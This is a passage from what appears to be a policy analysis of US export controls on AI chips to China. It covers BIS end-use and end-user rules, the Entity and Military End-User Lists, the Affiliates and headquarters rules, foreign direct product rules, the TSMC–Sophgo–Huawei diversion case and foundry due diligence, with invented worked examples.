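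Section 744.23 may not clearly authorise letters that cover a whole country. It lets BIS require a licence for an export "to a certain end-user" because of supercomputer risk, and that phrase sounds more like a named customer. The equivalent paragraph on military use does not contain those words. It is unclear whether the difference limits BIS's power, because the companies applied for licences instead of challenging the letters.

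A letter also binds only the company that receives it. An independent distributor with H20s in its warehouse would not automatically have the same duty, though it would need a licence if it knew the chips were going to a Chinese supercomputer. This gap matters little when one company controls most of the supply, but it would matter more for a chip that dozens of firms sold.

### Models trained for weapons, and a stalled proposal

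In a policy statement on 13 May 2025, BIS explicitly applied the catch-all rules to AI training. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use an item to train an AI model for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will serve military intelligence or a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme. This applies to any item under US jurisdiction, including chips below the thresholds.

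The statement covers sales to foreign cloud companies and changes in how cloud companies use chips they already own. US persons who support such training may also need a licence.

This interpreted existing rules rather than adding a new prohibition. Its main contribution was to treat training a model as a step towards the model's eventual use, so a seller cannot argue that the chips will only produce software. But it is hard to prove that a seller knew how a general-purpose model would be used. A company may train a chatbot for the public and license it to an intelligence agency a year later, and the chip seller would rarely have known of that plan when it sold the chips.

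The statement also doesn't cover ordinary military uses, such as army logistics. For those, the seller still has to consult § 744.21 and its list of items.

BIS had proposed a broader approach in July 2024. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended the rule on Chinese military users from listed items to everything under US jurisdiction, and applied it to Macau and all D:5 countries. It would also have created a category of "military-support end users" for companies that help armed forces without being part of them. Exporters would have needed a licence to supply these companies with any item on the control list. The proposal also covered civilian intelligence agencies and would have barred US persons from giving more kinds of support.

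BIS had not adopted it by August 2026. The eCFR text from that month still lists only weapons, military intelligence and advanced chipmaking as activities that US persons may not support. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of Part 744 from July 2026, has no section on military-support end users, and the summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention one.

For AI chips, not adopting the proposal probably made less difference than it seems. The existing rule covers gaming and data-centre chips for Chinese military users, so the proposal would mainly have added the EAR99 equipment used with those chips, such as racks, cables and fans.

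### One chip and three buyers

Suppose an American company makes a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 2, both too low for 3A090. The chip falls under 3A991 and can perform 40 trillion 32-bit operations a second. BIS has not sent the company a letter. Three organisations in China each want to buy 500 of the chips, and none of the three is on an end-user list.

Suppose a games company wants to buy 500 chips for a service that streams games to phones. The seller needs no licence, because the chip is below the export-control thresholds, the buyer is civilian and 500 chips are far too few for a supercomputer. But if the company turns out to have eight employees and no data centre, the seller has to ask more questions before shipping the chips.

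The university is the hardest of the three cases. Its biology department placed the order, but other laboratories on the same campus design radar for fighter aircraft. If the seller knows that those laboratories will use some of the chips, it needs a licence under § 744.21 and should expect a refusal. If only biologists will use them, the licence requirement depends on whether the whole university counts as a military end user. The definition covers an organisation whose activities are intended to support military end uses, but sets no minimum share for those activities. Some exporters might accept a signed letter from the biologists, but a careful one would apply for a licence or ask BIS.

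If one of the laboratories works on long-range missiles and will use the chips for that work, § 744.3 also applies. BIS then reviews the application under both policies.

The supercomputing centre wants the chips to upgrade a weather-forecasting machine that now performs 190 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. The new chips would add 20 petaflops, taking it past the 200-petaflop limit. If the seller knows this, it needs a licence even though the purpose is peaceful, and BIS will presume denial unless an exception applies. If the machine performed only 50 petaflops, the same 500 chips would need no licence under this rule.

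If all three ordered EAR99 fans instead, the games company, the supercomputing centre and the university's radar laboratory could receive them without a licence, but the university's missile laboratory could not.

### What happens after delivery

The main criticism of these rules is that the seller can't see how the chip is used after delivery. The university's biologists could lend their 500 chips to the radar laboratory the next month. Even if that loan needed a licence as an in-country transfer, the United States has little power to investigate or punish the people responsible, because they would be in China.

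The Bureau of Industry and Security has less control over chips below the thresholds than over faster ones, because most sales need no licence and it therefore has no application to examine or permit to attach conditions to. For H200-class chips, it began in January 2026 to require applicants for the easier review to certify that the deal breaks no end-use rule, and to list remote users from China and several other countries. The recipient also has to screen its own customers. Exporters therefore have to find out more about the later use of a chip on the technical list than about a slightly slower one, even if both go to the same building.

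Supporters of catch-all rules reply that they can deter sellers and create liability without perfect monitoring. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Large chip companies also have a lot to lose, and they keep emails, sales records and compliance files that investigators can read.

The case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, gives this argument some support. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company would plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined penalties for sales to a Chinese military university that develops supercomputers. The university had bought under another name, and prosecutors relied on evidence that employees in China knew who the customer was.

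But the sales ran from 2015 to 2021, so the penalty came years after the university had received the technology. The case was also easier than most, since the university was on the Entity List and some of the seller's employees knew the truth. It shows that a seller who knowingly makes such a sale can face a heavy penalty. It is much weaker evidence about a seller who asked reasonable questions and received false answers, because that seller may have broken no law.

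No one knows how many sales the rules have deterred. A company that drops a suspicious customer seldom announces it, and BIS does not publish a count.

The rules are stronger where they do not depend on what the seller can foresee. The missile and chip-factory provisions cover some sellers who cannot establish the facts, and BIS can use "is informed" letters to require a licence based on its own intelligence. Its November 2026 rule on data centres makes the owner or operator responsible for getting a licence if the use changes after delivery.

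BIS's handling of the H20 suggests that it did not think the knowledge test was enough. Since October 2022, sellers had needed a licence for chips like the H20 if they knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer. In April 2025, BIS required a licence for every H20 sale to China rather than leaving Nvidia to judge each customer under that rule.

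## Lists of named buyers and the question of who owns them

BIS can also publish the names of buyers it distrusts, so that sellers don't have to judge those buyers themselves. Two of its lists matter most for chips. The Entity List dates from February 1997 and at first named buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's Q&A page *Entity List*. The grounds for listing have since widened to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy in general. The Military End-User List is narrower and first appeared in December 2020, when it named 57 Chinese and 45 Russian companies, as National Law Review's *US Commerce Names “Military End Users”, Limits Access to Certain US Goods* reported.

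### How a company gets onto a list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on both lists. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to two higher bodies and finally to the President. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but cannot appeal to BIS if the committee refuses.

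To add a company to the Entity List, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for proving a crime. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* also allows the committee to list a company because its government keeps preventing American officials from checking where goods went. The committee cannot list US persons.

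The main differences between the lists are as follows.

| | Entity List | Military End-User List |
|---|---|---|
| Finding required | Activity, or a significant risk of activity, against US interests | The company is a military end user |
| Items that need a licence | Set for each entry; often everything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods | About fifty control-list entries, including 3A991 and 5A992 |
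| Licence exceptions | None, unless the rules or the entry allow one | One, for certain US government uses |
| Licensing policy | Set for each entry; generally a presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the deal, whether as purchaser, intermediary, final recipient or end user. Unlike most of the end-use rules, the list restrictions apply regardless of what the seller knows. BIS explained in the Federal Register in September 2025 that it can hold a seller liable for unknowingly supplying a listed company, although the seller's knowledge affects the penalty.

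A listing is much less restrictive than a full embargo. Exporters can apply for a licence, and the Entity List does not prohibit Americans from investing in a listed company, as Akin Gump's *New Designations of Chinese Entities Impose Varying Restrictions* points out.

### What a listing adds to the chip rules

A Chinese company needs a licence to receive an H100 whether or not it is on a list, so a listing can look redundant. Imagine two cloud companies in Shanghai that differ only in that one is on the Entity List for all items, with a presumption of denial. Their positions differ in several ways:

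- The unlisted company can usually buy gaming cards, ordinary server processors, racks and fans without a licence. The listed company needs a licence for all of them if they are under US jurisdiction.
- If both want H200s, the unlisted company can qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026. The listed company's application also has to pass the policy in its Entity List entry. When two policies apply and either requires denial, BIS refuses the licence.
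- The unlisted company may be able to buy data-centre chips in 3A090.b after the exporter notifies BIS. The listed company loses that exception.
- If the listed company buys American servers from a dealer in Dubai, or orders them for a building in Malaysia, the seller needs a licence because the company is a party to the deal. Some entries also carry footnotes that extend this to certain foreign-made goods.

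The Military End-User List adds less for a buyer inside China, where its main benefit is certainty, because the rule on military users already covers companies that BIS has not named. Even common electronics can need a licence for a military buyer. *Commerce Creates Military End User List Restricting US Exports*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, gives laptops and smartphones as examples. If a more advanced chip needs a licence for some other reason, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* still imposes a presumption of denial, so a military buyer does not qualify for the easier review of H200s.

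### From Huawei to Inspur

The best-known listing came before any technical control on AI chips. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, after a federal indictment had accused Huawei of deceiving US authorities to evade the law. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 26 places where the affiliates operated, from Belgium to Vietnam, and says BIS listed them because it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to get around its own listing. Three months later BIS added 46 more, according to the notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, bringing the total to 114 affiliates.

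In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations connected with Xinjiang, where China has detained and closely monitored Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. Twenty were government bodies, mostly police bureaus. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which develop facial recognition; iFlytek, which develops speech recognition; and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). According to Baker McKenzie, this appeared to be the first time BIS had used the list against companies accused of human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items under US export rules.

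These listings affected access to chips more than the same listings would today. Until the technical controls began in October 2022, Chinese competitors could buy the best American AI chips freely, while the eight companies needed a licence for any chip under US jurisdiction.

Biren and Moore Threads, which BIS listed in October 2023, are a different kind of target because they design their own GPUs. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) justifies the listing by what advanced chips can do for weapons and surveillance, and cites no particular military sale. The companies depend on foundries to make their chips, and Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that, because of a footnote in their entries, a foundry needs a licence before it can send them the finished chips. The listing therefore restricted the supply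 of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia as well as purchases from Nvidia.

BIS named 13 separate legal entities in that notice. Three of them, including Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings, had neither "Biren" nor "Moore Thread" in their names. A supplier who knew only the two brands would not have recognised them without the published list.

BIS left a gap in its controls on Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, by listing too few of its companies. It listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023 but did not list any subsidiaries until March 2025, when it added six. For those two years, exporters could treat the six subsidiaries much like other unlisted Chinese customers. The newsletter Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control* called this a known loophole and predicted that closing it would reduce large American chip companies' revenue.

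BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the subsidiaries had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, partly by acquiring American products. BIS set a policy of denial for them, which is stricter than a presumption of denial. In the same notice, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. It also added Nettrix, a server company that BIS said had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a supercomputer maker on the list since 2019.

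### Restricting only the named company

Under the rule now in force, a listing covers the company BIS names and any part of it in the same country that is not legally distinct. This includes a branch, even if it trades under another name, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary, even if the listed parent wholly owns it. Before the Affiliates Rule, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was also outside the listing, unless BIS had listed the office or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

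BIS has some ways to deal with fronts. It can tell a seller that it needs a licence to supply a certain customer because of an unacceptable risk that the customer is a shell for a listed company. It can also list an address, so that the restriction covers every company using it, including those whose names BIS does not know.

Exporters can check a list of names quickly, but listed companies can evade it easily because setting up a new company takes less work than investigating one. In September 2025 BIS acknowledged that listed companies could set up new firms to deceive exporters, and that it had spent considerable time adding affiliates through separate rules.

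### Following the shares

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to remove the need to list affiliates one by one. It automatically extended restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by parties on either list or under certain Treasury sanctions. BIS modelled the ownership test on one the Treasury had long used for its own sanctions.

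BIS adds together the holdings of different listed owners. In its example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a customer and another owns 15 percent. The total is 50 percent, so the customer is restricted. The customer is subject to the same restrictions as its more tightly restricted owner, even if that owner has the smaller stake.

If the restricted customer owns half of another company, that company is restricted too, even though the original listed owners have only a 25 percent economic interest in it. The rule does not automatically cover a listed company's parent or a sister company that the parent owns. BIS tells exporters to be cautious with parents of listed companies and with customers in which listed owners have a large minority stake.

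BIS also added Red Flag 29 to its guidance. A seller who knows that a customer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake. If it cannot, it must treat the customer as restricted and get any licence that the owner's listing requires, unless an exception applies. Hiding the size of the stake therefore should not help a buyer once the seller knows of a listed owner. A seller who does not know of one may still be liable if the stake turns out to be 50 percent or more.

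### Following the headquarters

The headquarters rule of November 2023 applies whether or not a buyer is on a list. A Chinese games company's office in Paris needs a licence for an H100 because its parent is in China, even if nobody suspects the company of anything.

The rule's status became unclear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion by finding that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

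BIS replied to the exporters on 31 May that the requirement still applied. Until further notice, it allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term.

Sellers still have to research ownership under the headquarters rule, because a customer's ultimate parent may be several companies up the ownership chain. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to identify the ultimate parent of every customer, wherever the customer operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security guidance gives no percentage at which an owner becomes an ultimate parent. The lack of a threshold can determine whether the rule covers a joint venture, though it matters little for a wholly owned subsidiary.

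### One corporate family, three answers

Suppose Northlake Group, an invented cloud company headquartered in Shanghai, is on the Entity List for all items. The table shows whether each approach would require a licence to sell H100s to companies connected to it. It excludes licences that the destination or end use might require anyway.

| Customer | Named company only (in force) | 50 percent ownership (suspended) | Headquarters (in force for advanced chips) |
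|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake's Beijing branch, which is not a separate company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Northlake Servers in Shenzhen, wholly owned by Northlake Group | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Singapore company, 60 percent owned by Northlake Servers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian data centre: Northlake Group owns 35 percent, another listed Chinese company 15 percent, and the Malaysian investor that runs it 50 percent | No | Yes | Probably not |
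| A Berlin robotics company: Northlake Group owns 30 percent and its German founders the rest | No | No, once the seller has confirmed the stakes | No |
| The Dubai subsidiary of a new Shanghai company, founded by a former Northlake manager and with no listed shareholders | No | No | Yes |

The ownership and headquarters tests give different results for the Dubai company and the Malaysian one. Northlake may secretly control the Dubai company, but the ownership test does not cover it if the manager holds the shares. The headquarters test covers it without any link to Northlake, because its parent is in Shanghai. The ownership test works better for the Malaysian company, because two companies on the list own half of it and it is not clearly Chinese.

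The headquarters rule covers only advanced chips and computers, so the headquarters column does not apply to a rack or a gaming card. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the Beijing branch is the only customer in the table that needs a licence for these goods because of Northlake's listing, assuming the seller has no sign that they are really for Northlake itself.

The suspension can also matter for top chips within China. Northlake Servers needs a licence for H200s in any case, but as an unlisted company it can ask for case-by-case review, though BIS could still refuse. Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS would also apply the licensing policy in the parent's entry, so the application would normally start with a presumption of denial.

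A headquarters test would also miss some buyers, such as a Dubai trader that BIS has listed for diverting chips but that has no parent in an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese company could try to escape the test by moving its headquarters to Singapore, though that is slower and more conspicuous than registering another subsidiary.

### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. China agreed to suspend, for the same period, its new export controls on rare earths (metals needed for magnets, motors and many electronic products) and related measures. Even while the Affiliates Rule was in force, a temporary licence exempted many sales to allied countries and many joint ventures with American or allied companies.

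Egan, Fisch and colleagues observe in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension covered the whole rule, including affiliates of listed companies that are not Chinese. A subsidiary of a listed Russian company therefore benefited from a deal between the United States and China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It gave no policy reason in its notice for the two extra months and left the public comments on the original rule for a later rulemaking.

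### Is the Affiliates Rule worth its cost?

Companies' most practical complaint is that ownership is hard to check. The government's combined screening list would no longer include every restricted customer, and many private companies do not publish their shareholders. BIS conceded both points. The test can also be harsher than the Treasury's, which generally adds together only the stakes of owners under the same type of sanctions. Cleary Trade Watch gives the example of a customer that is 45 percent owned by a company on the Military End-User List and 10 percent owned by one on the Entity List. The 10 percent owner's much broader restrictions would apply to everything the customer buys.

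BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. At its standard estimates of about half an hour per application and 15 hours per appeal, that comes to roughly 650 hours of paperwork for all exporters together. This total leaves out the work of investigating thousands of customers who turn out to need no licence, which is probably the larger burden. The number of applications is also a poor measure of how many companies the rule would cover, because a supplier may drop a restricted customer and never apply.

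In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. They lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and their bank borrowing, profitability and employment fell. The study covers many industries and measures costs to American sellers, so it does not show how much a listing hurts a Chinese AI company. But its findings suggest that an ownership rule could discourage more trade than it formally restricts.

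On cost, BIS replies that many exporters already investigate ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions and can buy the data from specialist firms. It also offered to exclude affiliates that posed no significant risk of diversion. The argument about existing checks is more persuasive for a multinational chip company than for a small distributor of computer parts, which may have had little reason to trace the shareholders of an ordinary customer in Asia.

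Critics can also point to retaliation, since China announced its new rare-earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the two governments were fighting over much else, but they treated the measures as comparable in their later exchange. A rule meant to stop diversion is harder to justify if it gives China a reason to withhold materials that American manufacturers need.

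Trading the rule away has a less visible drawback. BIS had told exporters that its old approach was not sufficient to protect national security, then returned to it six weeks later. Foreign governments may conclude that other security controls are negotiable too, and companies have less reason to invest in ownership checks for a rule that may never return. Supporters of the truce could answer that a suspension is justified if it secures essential materials, and that BIS can still list dangerous subsidiaries individually.

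Inspur's two-year gap is the best argument against relying on that. The Affiliates Rule would have restricted subsidiaries in which Inspur Group held at least half the shares as soon as BIS listed the parent. But for the most advanced chips, the headquarters rule already applies to many such subsidiaries outside China. The case for bringing back the Affiliates Rule is therefore strongest for goods below the chip thresholds, joint ventures like the Malaysian data centre, and licence applications from unlisted subsidiaries in China.

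## How the rules reach chips made or traded outside the United States

The headquarters rule can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies because US jurisdiction covers most advanced chips, including those that never enter the United States. Taiwan makes most AI chips, and South Korea supplies most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A finished chip can go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a buyer in Dubai without passing through the United States, so a law limited to shipments from the United States would miss much of the trade.

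BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods in two ways. The de minimis rule depends on the American parts in a product, and the foreign direct product rules depend on the American technology, software or machinery used to make it.

### Counting American parts

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. This limit applies to items going to China, but it is 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. Content counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to be sent to that destination by itself.

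US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished item

Suppose a French company sells a $400,000 test system containing $80,000 of American parts that would need a licence for export to China. The US share is 20 percent, so this rule would cover a sale of the system to Iran but not to China. With $120,000 of such parts, the share would be 30 percent and the rule would cover both sales.

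For some goods, including certain chipmaking equipment, BIS has set the de minimis limit at zero. Morrison Foerster notes that the de minimis rule also does not apply to BIS's November 2026 control on data centres, so a restricted American chip remains under that control even inside a foreign-made server.

The rule rarely applies to chips made in Taiwan, which may contain no American parts. The formula leaves out the design software and the factory's machines, which make up most of the American contribution.

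### Following the machines

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* fill that gap by making some foreign-made items subject to the EAR. An item can be covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American machine on the production line can be enough to bring an item under the EAR.

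Three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to exceed the AI chip thresholds without US technology, software and tools. In practice, this part of the test covers nearly every advanced chip in the world.

A Danish hospital can still buy a Taiwanese-made H100 without a licence, because no restriction applies to the destination, buyer or use. But it would need a licence to resell the chip to China.

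BIS gathered the direct product rules into § 734.9 in February 2022. According to the Federal Register (2022), they had previously been split between the EAR's general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List. Each rule sets a product scope and usually a country or end-user scope, in which case it covers only items that meet both.

| Version | Foreign-made items | Destination or company |
|---|---|---|
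| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | Chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" paragraphs | Worldwide |
| Footnote 1: Huawei and its listed affiliates | Any item made with specified US technology, software or machinery | The listed company is a party, or the item will go into its products |
| Footnote 4: certain Chinese supercomputer and AI chip companies | Any item, with a longer list of qualifying technology and software | As for footnote 1 |
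| Footnote 5: certain companies that support advanced chipmaking | Specified chipmaking equipment and related items | As for footnote 1, with exemptions for some allied countries |

The Huawei version came first, in May 2020, when BIS began to require a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. In August it extended the requirement to chips made to other companies' designs. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes footnote 4, which BIS created in 2022, as a reuse of the Huawei approach.

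Unlike an ordinary Entity List restriction, these footnote rules depend on what the seller knows. According to a BIS summary, footnote 4 applies only if the seller knows that the item will go to a listed company or into its products. Section 734.9(h) has no such condition and covers a chip based on its performance and how the factory made it, whoever the customer is.

At first, § 734.9(h) covered chips bound for China. BIS added more destinations in October 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide. That rule also created a worldwide licence requirement for the fastest chips, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. In November 2026 BIS removed that licence requirement but kept the worldwide scope.

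The direct product rules also apply to HBM, so Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean suppliers, now need a US licence to send restricted memory stacks to China from their factories in South Korea.

A dealer who buys a chip after several resales cannot tell which machines the foundry used to make it. The EAR therefore include a model certificate, reproduced by CustomsMobile, in which an authorised official of the supplier certifies that an item is subject to the EAR for certain future transactions.

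### One Chinese design, made in Taiwan

Suppose Qinghe, an invented company in Hangzhou that is not on any list, designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000. A Taiwanese foundry makes the chip on a 5-nanometre process and packages it with Korean memory.

1. The chip contains no American parts, so its US share is zero and the de minimis rule does not apply.
2. The foundry uses American etching and inspection machines, which satisfies the technology part of § 734.9(h).
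3. The TPP is above 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and meets the rest of the product scope.
4. The destination scope is worldwide, so the chip is subject to the EAR even before Qinghe chooses a delivery address.
5. A chip in 3A090.a needs a licence for China. The foundry has to apply for it, and BIS presumes denial.

If Qinghe asked for delivery to its sales office in Berlin, the foundry would still need a licence under the headquarters rule. The easier review that BIS introduced in January 2026 would not help, because it applies only to chips exported from the United States. A chip shipped to China from another country still faces a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026).

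Suppose Qinghe cuts the TPP to 1,000. The chip is no longer in 3A090, so § 734.9(h) does not cover it on its true specifications. But if BIS had put Qinghe on the Entity List with footnote 4, the foundry would need a licence for the slower chip too.

US jurisdiction can extend to a chip that never leaves China if the factory that made it used American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in breach of US rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce that guidance.

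### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC had said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the tightened direct product rule took full effect.

The dies had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS in August 2026 that TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. He put the number of dies in the "millions". Outside estimates range from more than two million (CSIS, a think tank) to about 2.9 million (SemiAnalysis, a research firm). Huawei's later 910C chip uses two such dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

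Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese governments.

Two rules already covered these dies. Footnote 1 restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei, although TSMC could argue that it did not know Huawei was the customer. The technical rule was harder to escape because a chip with a TPP above 4,800 needed a licence for China even if Sophgo really was the buyer. The 910B's commonly reported speed of 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 5,120.

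Moolenaar wrote that TSMC faced a potential $1 billion penalty. The figure is consistent with US law, which allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

So the failure was in verification, because a Chinese company could, in Moolenaar's words, "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. In October 2023, BIS had given foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could also exceed the performance threshold.

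### Presuming that a chip is restricted

BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025 and put Sophgo on the Entity List the same month. The rule shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies, which must treat a logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better as falling under 3A090.a unless they can rebut that presumption. The January 2025 version gave them three ways to do so.

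- An approved or authorised company designed the chip. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorised if they had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agreed to have the foundry report on them to BIS.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attested that the transistor count was below the limit.
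- One of 24 approved packaging companies packaged the chip and gave the same attestation.

The basic limit of 30 billion transistors applies to the whole package. To estimate the count, a company multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a single die reaches the limit at 300 square millimetres, well under half the area of an H100 die.

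Under the authorised-designer route, the foundry must still check its customers by completing a vetting form for each designer. An unexplained "yes" to a warning question on the form is a red flag. The foundry then reports to BIS every quarter on the products and quantities it has sold. BIS gave foundries this job partly because only a few can make chips this advanced, while there are far more designers and packaging companies.

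Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, a company that has applied can keep authorised status for 180 days.

The rule also had a legal weakness because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that a foundry might conclude it could ship unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the required checks. As far as the committee knew, foundries were still complying.

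### Fewer ways out since November 2026

BIS kept the presumption in its November 2026 rule but closed two of the routes for many designers. The details come from 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times. A foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count, its own or a packaging company's, if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For those companies, only the route for approved or authorised designers remains.

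The table applies this account to a chip with 10 billion transistors, made on a 7-nanometre process. Every designer in it is invented.

| Designer | Routes before the change | Routes now |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch company with no foreign parent | Authorised status, approval or transistor count | The same |
| Singaporean company with no foreign parent | Approval or transistor count | Approval |
| Singaporean company with a parent in Shanghai | Transistor count | None |
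| Company in Hangzhou | Transistor count | None |

The last two designers cannot apply for approval because BIS excludes companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. It considers them likely to face heavy pressure to mislead foundries. Their foundry would therefore need a licence even for a television chip. This helps explain TSMC's reported pause in deliveries.

The change targets Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. 이 reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes it closed. Packaging companies, including the six Korean ones on the approved list, also lose a quick way to handle those designers' chips.

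BIS dropped the transistor count for these countries, accepting that it would stop many more harmless chips so that fewer restricted ones would get through.

### Other governments' catch-all laws

Several governments have their own rules, which matter most where the United States lacks jurisdiction or has difficulty enforcing it. The table covers five measures that affect AI chips.

| Place | What triggers the measure | Does it bind an exporter outside US jurisdiction? |
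|---|---|---|
| European Union, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 | A weapons-of-mass-destruction use, or a military use in a country under an arms embargo, when the authorities inform the exporter or the exporter is aware of it | Yes, for exports from the EU |
| Japan, revised rules from October 2025 | Military use or a military user, with wider duties for designated goods | Yes, for exports from Japan |
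| Malaysia, July 2025 permit requirement | A high-performance AI chip of US origin leaving or passing through the country | Yes, but only for American chips |
| Taiwan, June 2025 listing | A sale of strategic goods to Huawei, SMIC or another listed party | Yes, for exporters in Taiwan |
| Singapore, prosecutions begun in February 2025 | Alleged fraud on the suppliers of servers | Yes, if the alleged fraud breaks Singaporean law |

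Article 4 covers goods that are not on the EU's dual-use list. If the authorities tell an exporter that a product may serve one of the prohibited uses, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter who is already aware of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

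It is unclear how far the military part applies to China, a problem the weapons-of-mass-destruction part does not have. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the EU's Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by the European Council, a separate body of national leaders. Member states could therefore disagree on whether the military part covers a European company's sale of an unlisted chip to a Chinese defence contractor.

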